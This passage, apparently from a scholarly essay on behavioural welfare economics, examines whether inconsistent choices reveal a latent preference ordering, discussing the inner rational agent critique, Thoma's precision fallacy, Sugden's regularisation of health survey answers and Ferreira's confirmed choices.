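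A precise ranking can also be wrong. Suppose a student's true ranking, from best to worst, is a, b, c, d, and her only mistake is to pick d when the menu is just c and d. She then never picks c when d is available, because she takes a or b whenever either is on the menu. The relation therefore ranks all six pairs but wrongly puts d above c.

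## Whether there is an underlying preference to recover

An observer who infers a welfare ordering from choices assumes that the ordering exists, that it stays the same across menus and frames, and that the person is better off with whatever ranks higher in it. Bernheim avoids assuming that people have such an ordering. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, go further and argue that there is no general reason to expect one, even in people who make no errors. If they are right, the driver may have no underlying ranking of route C for an observer to recover.

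### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues identify four features of the approach they criticise:

1. Economists use it when people's choices depend on circumstances that seem to have nothing to do with their interests.
2. It measures welfare by a person's latent preferences, which are those she would reveal if limits of attention, information, cognitive ability and self-control never led her into error.
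3. Latent preferences express the person's own judgement of what is good for her, and need not track anything objective, such as her wealth or health.
4. Latent preferences don't vary with the context.

In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) counts Manzini and Mariotti's categorising model and Salant and Rubinstein's work on frames among the methods that face this criticism.

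Anyone who accepts all four must assume that a person who reasoned without error would arrive at one consistent ranking. Infante and colleagues call this supposed capacity the inner rational agent. They object that the method treats people as if they consisted of a perfect reasoner inside a faulty psychological shell, though they know that no economist believes this literally.

Their example is Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is displayed more prominently. A consistent ranking of sums of money would need little explanation, because the sums already have an order. Joe's ranking of cake and fruit is supposed to express only his own judgement, so any consistency in it must come from how he reasons. Economists who use the approach list the ways reasoning can go wrong, but they don't describe correct reasoning or explain how it would produce a ranking.

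Psychologists can explain what Joe does without the idea of a latent preference. A prominent display draws his attention to the taste of the cake, so taste gets more weight in his decision. Calling some other distribution of attention the correct one would add nothing to the explanation.

Correct reasoning might also leave the question open. Thoma discusses SuperReasoner, an imaginary figure with perfect information, intelligence and willpower but the same feelings as Joe. SuperReasoner would know exactly how the cake and the fruit would affect Joe's health and how much Joe would enjoy each. If these facts don't settle which is better, he could take whichever is in front of him without making a mistake.

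One might reply that SuperReasoner, being perfectly rational, would pick a ranking, arbitrarily if necessary, and stick to it, because others can exploit people who choose inconsistently. But that ranking wouldn't be Joe's, and Thoma points out that the observer has no way to work out which arbitrary ranking SuperReasoner would adopt.

### Joe at the counter and at the mirror

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose reply Infante and colleagues discuss, thinks an observer can sometimes identify a latent preference without assuming there is an inner agent. In his version of the story, Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman takes this as evidence that Joe cares more about health and appearance than about sweets, and therefore really prefers the fruit.

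Infante and colleagues answer by adding detail to the story. Their Joe cares about his health and appearance, but also about small pleasures. He admires willpower, but thinks there is a place for spontaneity. At the counter, hungry and looking at the cake, he decides that this is an occasion for pleasure. Later, in front of the mirror, he regrets it. But if he had brought too little money for the cake, he would have regretted having to eat the fruit. To conclude that he really prefers fruit, Hausman has to assume that Joe judges correctly at the mirror and wrongly at the counter. Asking Joe which of the two is his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is.

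Hausman also suggests running experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues object that two apparently unbiased methods can give different rankings. For some pairs of options, people tend to choose one when asked to pick between them, but put a higher price on the other when asked to price each, and neither method is obviously wrong.

This is a good objection to using regret as a general test, but it doesn't show that nobody has a settled preference. A smoker who wishes he didn't smoke, and says so even while lighting a cigarette, is in a different position from Joe. Infante and colleagues claim only that we have no general reason to expect latent preferences. An observer can still look for evidence that a particular person has one, though inconsistent choices alone are not such evidence.

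### Consistency as a requirement

Later defenders of the approach have tried to do without the inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, distinguishes roughly between how a person reasons (procedural rationality) and whether her attitudes fit together (structural rationality). Beck argues that structural rationality is enough to make sense of correcting someone's preferences. On this view, the observer can ask which preferences would be coherent and need not imagine a process that produces them.

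Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, grants for the sake of argument that people ought to have consistent preferences, and argues that this still doesn't tell the observer what they are. Suppose someone is comparing three flats:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

A woman choosing between three flats, C, D and E, prefers D to C because it is larger and has a shorter commute. She prefers E to D because it is larger and closer to nature. But she prefers C to E because it has a shorter commute and is closer to nature. These preferences form a cycle, so if she ought to be consistent, she should change at least one of them. Changing just one could give her the ranking E-D-C, C-E-D or D-C-E. The requirement of consistency and her wishes about size, commuting and nature may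 not favour any one of these rankings over the others. Until she settles on one, there may be no fact about which flat is best for her.

Vague wishes cause a similar problem. Suppose someone cares only whether her flat is tasteful. Replacing one ornate golden door handle can't make a tasteless flat tasteful, so she is indifferent to each small change. But enough small changes would turn a flat she doesn't want into one she does. A consistent ranking needs a sharp boundary between tasteful and tasteless flats, and her wish is too vague to determine one.

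Thoma's argument doesn't depend on how people reason, so it applies to Beck's proposal as well as to the inner agent. Hausman has since conceded that the constraints of decision theory are idealisations, as Thoma (2023) notes in *Reply to Hausman*.

### Overlooked options and unsettled tastes

Like Bernheim's objection to modelling the process, this criticism is much weaker when people don't know something about their options. Thoma gives the example of a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who avoids mince pies because he doesn't know they contain no meat. He has chosen badly by his own standards, and he would say so if he learned what was in them. The observer can recognise the mistake without asking how a perfect reasoner would choose.

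Joe's case also involves attention, but to the features of the options. He sees both the cake and the fruit, and the display changes how much attention he gives to taste and how much to health. There may be no correct balance between the two. This objection largely doesn't apply to the attention filters of Masatlioglu and colleagues, which describe which options people notice. It applies fully to a model in which people notice everything but give some features too much weight.

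Even when a person merely overlooks options, the observer may have to assume more about her preferences than she would confirm. The observer concluded that the supermarket customer prefers x to y only because she prefers x to a third product, z, and prefers z to y. This inference assumes that her preferences are transitive. If she compares products the way Thoma's flat-hunter compares flats, she could have both of those preferences and still prefer y to x.

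Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, accepts that people can have false beliefs but warns against inferring them from choices. People often choose between gambles as if they had the probabilities wrong, even when the experimenter has just told them the correct ones. They would repeat those probabilities accurately if asked, so their choices don't reveal a false belief for the observer to correct.

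In some framing effects, there is nothing to correct. Sugden imagines someone who has won a competition and can take either €100 or an even chance of €250 or nothing. She might regard both the €100 and the €250 as gains, or she might feel that she already has €100 and that the gamble could lose it or gain her another €150. The gamble is likely to seem less attractive in the second case. Both descriptions are accurate, and Sugden thinks it makes no sense to ask which is correct. If her choice changes with the description, she may have no underlying preference that one of the choices fails to express.

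Categorising may keep people from acting on a preference, or it may change the preference itself. The visitor who passed over the Mexican restaurant on a long list may have ignored it to save effort. If so, she would probably switch when reminded of it. But seeing several Italian restaurants may have put her in the mood for pasta, in which case she would keep to her choice. Manzini and Mariotti's model treats the Mexican restaurant as better for her in both cases.

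If we assume that errors are small, the voter who answered L-C-R in one survey and C-R-L in another can only have the underlying ordering C-L-R. But he may have no precise view of the parties. He may agree with the Left on taxes and the Right on crime, and each survey may have happened to remind him of a different issue. In that case, C-L-R is a product of the observer's assumption about errors rather than the voter's own ordering.

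### Regularising answers for a public purpose

Governments often have to make decisions for people whose preferences are inconsistent. Sugden discusses a method that Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed in 2001 for health surveys. A public health service with a limited budget has to compare treatments that help different patients, so it wants to know how bad people think various states of health are. Economists put these states on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health.

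In one type of question, people are given a health state and asked what chance of full health, with death as the alternative, would be just as good. According to expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, that chance is the value of the state. In the other type, people are given the chance and asked which health state, if certain, would be just as good. The two types of question should give the same values, but they usually don't.

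Bleichrodt and his co-authors blame loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Suppose a health state is worth 0.6 to someone, and losses count double for her. When a question offers her that state for certain, she treats the other outcomes as gains or losses relative to it. A 75 percent chance of full health is a gain of 0.4 with probability 0.75, which comes to 0.3. The 25 percent chance of death is a loss of 0.6 with probability 0.25, which comes to 0.15 and doubles to 0.3. The gain and the loss balance, so she answers 75 percent, and a naive observer would value the state at 0.75.

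If the other question offers her the same gamble first, nothing in it feels like a loss. She then says the gamble is as good as a state worth 0.75, which is better than the state she started with.

Their correction is to fit a model that includes loss aversion and distorted probabilities, then keep only the estimated values of the health states. In this example, they would reduce the weight on losses from 2 to 1 and value the first state at 0.6.

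Sugden rejects the interpretation that 0.6 is her true valuation and the rest is bias, because expected utility theory only requires a person's choices to be consistent with one another. Many sets of valuations meet that requirement, and the theory provides no way to tell which is truly hers. He suggests that the method instead regularises her answers, turning them into a consistent ranking that officials can use. Private citizens may take one choice at a time and not care whether their choices are consistent, but officials act on behalf of others, and people can reasonably expect them to justify their decisions consistently.

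Sugden describes regularisation in three parts. The official chooses a descriptive theory D of how people choose, a normative theory N of how judgements about welfare should fit together, and a function ρ that turns any preferences allowed by D into preferences allowed by N. If P(D) and P(N) are the sets of preferences that the two theories allow, the official might want two conditions to hold:

- **Inclusion:** P(N) ⊆ P(D), so the descriptive theory allows for people who are already consistent.
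- **Conservation:** ρ(≽) = ≽ for every ≽ in P(N), so regularisation leaves those people's preferences as they are.

The method for health surveys satisfies both, because expected utility theory is the special case in which losses get no extra weight and people don't distort probabilities.

The official still has a lot of discretion. Bleichrodt and his co-authors attribute people's caution about risk partly to how much people value each state, so they preserve some of it. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's theory, on which they built, most caution about modest gambles comes from effects that the correction would remove. An official who started from that theory would treat people as nearly indifferent to such risks. The official could also skip the descriptive theory and look for the consistent preferences that best fit the raw answers, which may produce another ranking.

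Regularisation suits decisions that someone has to make anyway, like the employer's choice of which pension fund to keep. It gives weaker support to nudges. An official may steer people towards whatever ranks highest after regularisation, but according to Sugden the official can't claim to be correcting people's errors and should be open about being paternalistic. Sugden offers all this as a sympathetic reading of someone else's method, but he would rather judge policies by the opportunities they give people.

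### Following people's own judgement

Thoma argues that economists can respect people's own judgement without assuming that people have consistent preferences. She starts from a dilemma about latent preferences. If they are supposed to exist in a person's mind already, everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgement, which is implausible. If they are only the preferences the person would have under better conditions, they may have little to do with what that person wants now. For example, someone who knew everything might no longer want to read or learn, but that has no bearing on whether she should read a book today.

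Thoma's solution starts from people's desires about particular features of the options, such as wanting a snack that is tasty, healthy and cheap. People combine these desires into a preference when they have to choose, and they can make mistakes, as the vegetarian does. But the desires may be too imprecise to determine a single ranking. If one snack is healthy and tasty but expensive, and another is tasty and cheap but unhealthy, either choice may be a reasonable way to combine them.

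Thoma's argument gives a new justification for Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation. If someone never picks y when x is available, x probably serves their desires better. If their choice varies with the context and there is no clear evidence of a mistake, the observer should leave the two unranked. Thoma thus explains why an incomplete ranking might be accurate. She acknowledges that her view still allows some paternalism, because an official could overrule people who misjudge how to get what they want.

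Ferreira would count only confirmed choices, those the person, at the time of the evaluation, would want herself to make again from the same menu in the same circumstances. Suppose Norah used to order pork chops at her local restaurant but now orders the vegetable roast, because she has come to object to animal suffering. The unambiguous choice relation can't rank the two dishes. If she confirms only her recent choices, the observer can conclude that the roast is now better for her. Under Ferreira's method, even consistent choices may not count. If a smoker always chooses to smoke but says he would want himself not to, the observer should leave open whether smoking or not smoking is better for him.

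Ferreira cites a survey by Benjamin and colleagues which suggests that such conflicts are common. They gave 929 people hypothetical choices, such as one between a job with more sleep and a job with more pay, and asked which option people thought they would choose and which they would want themselves to choose. The two answers differed in 28 percent of 7,302 pairs. This is good evidence that people don't automatically endorse what they expect to do. But the survey didn't observe any real choices, and it doesn't show that people's wishes are more stable than their choices.

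Joe is a problem for this proposal too, because he might confirm the cake at the counter and the fruit at the mirror. Ferreira recommends asking under favourable conditions, for example by giving people information, describing the options in several ways and pointing out inconsistencies. This should help people who haven't thought about the question, but Joe may have thought about it carefully in both places.

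Ferreira also accepts that the answer holds only for the time of the evaluation. Norah may say today that she wouldn't want to repeat last week's trip to the theatre only because she has a hangover, and she might love to go next week. Her confirmed choices may even form a cycle. The observer learns from them what she endorses now, which can be a good basis for a decision about today, but they needn't reflect a lasting preference.

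### The observer's own values

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue that an observer can't interpret inconsistent choices without deciding which values to give up. They formulate four principles:

- **Normative individualism:** x can be better than y for a person only if she chooses x over y in at least one context, and it must be better if she does so in every context.
- **Choice context-independence:** her choices don't depend on the context.
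- **Normative context-independence:** what is better for her doesn't depend on the context.
- **Consumer sovereignty:** in each context, whatever she chooses is better for her.

If people's choices never depended on context, an observer could accept all four. But Joe's choices do depend on it. Under consumer sovereignty, cake is better for him at one counter and fruit at another, while normative context-independence requires the same answer at both. Normative individualism can't determine which is better, because he chooses each at one of the counters.

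Observers who model the decision process keep normative context-independence and give up consumer sovereignty. Some of their conclusions also conflict with normative individualism. In Rubinstein and Salant's example of large mistakes, the observer concludes that a is better than b for someone who always ranked b above a.

Values also affect what the observer treats as context. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev describe a voter whose opinion of a politician called Smith depends partly on how often he sees Smith on social media. The observer thinks this exposure is irrelevant to how good a candidate Smith is, so treats it as context. The voter also doesn't know that Smith manipulates people, and the observer thinks he should care about this. The voter might disagree with the observer on both points.

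Kolmar (2026), in *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics*, makes the broader claim that any version of revealed-preference welfare economics definite enough to rank alternatives relies on objectivist assumptions. Objectivists think that some things are good for people whatever their attitudes. Economists who infer welfare from choices usually consider themselves subjectivists, who think that what is good for a person depends on her own attitudes. Kolmar argues that choices leave too much open for these economists to remain neutral about what people should value. They have to decide, among other things, how to divide up the alternatives, which rule people use to choose, and how satisfying a preference affects a person's experience. People may also have no experience of the alternatives they are choosing between.

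This seems too strong for some assumptions in models of choice. Whether a customer looked in the second aisle is a factual question that eye-tracking could answer. It is harder to see what could show that traffic is irrelevant to the driver's welfare, or that the woman who wants to go to the cinema is better off following her desire than her sense of duty. An observer who builds such a judgement into the model is making a claim about what is good for someone, and should defend it as one.

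Even a real and consistent preference ordering might not measure how well a person's life goes. As Infante and colleagues explain, Hausman thinks people's preferences are often useful evidence about their well-being but don't constitute it. Someone who gives money to strangers may get what she prefers without being better off herself. Some philosophers count only the preferences a person would have if she were fully informed. Ferreira classes such theories as objective, because they rely on judgements the person hasn't made.

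Thoma notes that another reason to follow people's preferences is that officials ought to respect citizens' autonomy or stay neutral between different ideas of a good life. On this view, the observer doesn't have to show that satisfying the ordering makes anyone better off, but must still show that the ordering is the person's own, which brings back the difficulty with latent preferences.

### If the ordering is only a construct

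The theorems about which choices fit which process don't depend on whether anyone has a welfare ordering. If a person's choices violate Weak WARP, she isn't choosing as Manzini and Mariotti's categorising model describes, whether or not she has such an ordering. A model that fits can still predict what people will choose from new menus.

Some conclusions about welfare can also be restated as conclusions about choices. Manzini and Mariotti show that if a person categorises options before choosing, removing an option she didn't pick can't make her worse off. Without a welfare ordering, this means that if the removal changes her choice, she picks the new option over the old one when offered just the two. That may still be useful to someone designing a menu, but they can call the change an improvement only if they trust choices from pairs.

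Other conclusions hold only if people have the preferences that the observer attributes to them. To estimate how many of the employees who follow a default would prefer to join the pension plan, Goldin and Reck have to assume that these employees have a preference. Similarly, Benkert and Netzer look for the frame in which a person makes the fewest mistakes, but a choice can be a mistake only if some ordering of the options is correct.

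The observer accepts only the comparisons that all the candidate orderings share because any of them might be the true one. If none is true, this reason for caution no longer applies. An official who needs a complete ranking can't choose a wrong one in that sense, and could choose among the candidate orderings on other grounds, such as simplicity. An observer might instead see each ordering as an acceptable way to settle what the person hasn't decided. But the candidate orderings depend on the assumed process and needn't match what the person has left open, as with the undecided voter, who had only one candidate ordering.

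Sugden's condition of Conservation helps to show which methods would still make sense. Suppose that someone's choices obey WARP on every menu, or that she displays the same ordering every time:

| Method | What the observer concludes |
|---|---|
| Unambiguous choice | The ranking she displays |
| Closest ordering (Apesteguia and Ballester) | The ranking she displays |
| Categories, transitive preference | The ranking she displays |
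| Small errors, four alternatives | Three of the six comparisons |
| Attention filter | Nothing |

An official who only wants a consistent ranking has no reason to reject one that a person already displays, so models of small errors or attention filters would be odd tools for this purpose. The official could add a rule that keeps the displayed ranking whenever it is a candidate, but for consistent people that rule alone would determine the ranking. It makes sense to doubt a consistent person's choices only if she might have a preference that differs from the one she displays. An observer who uses an attention filter therefore relies heavily on there being a real preference to find. The best evidence for one is that people change their choice when they see what they had missed.
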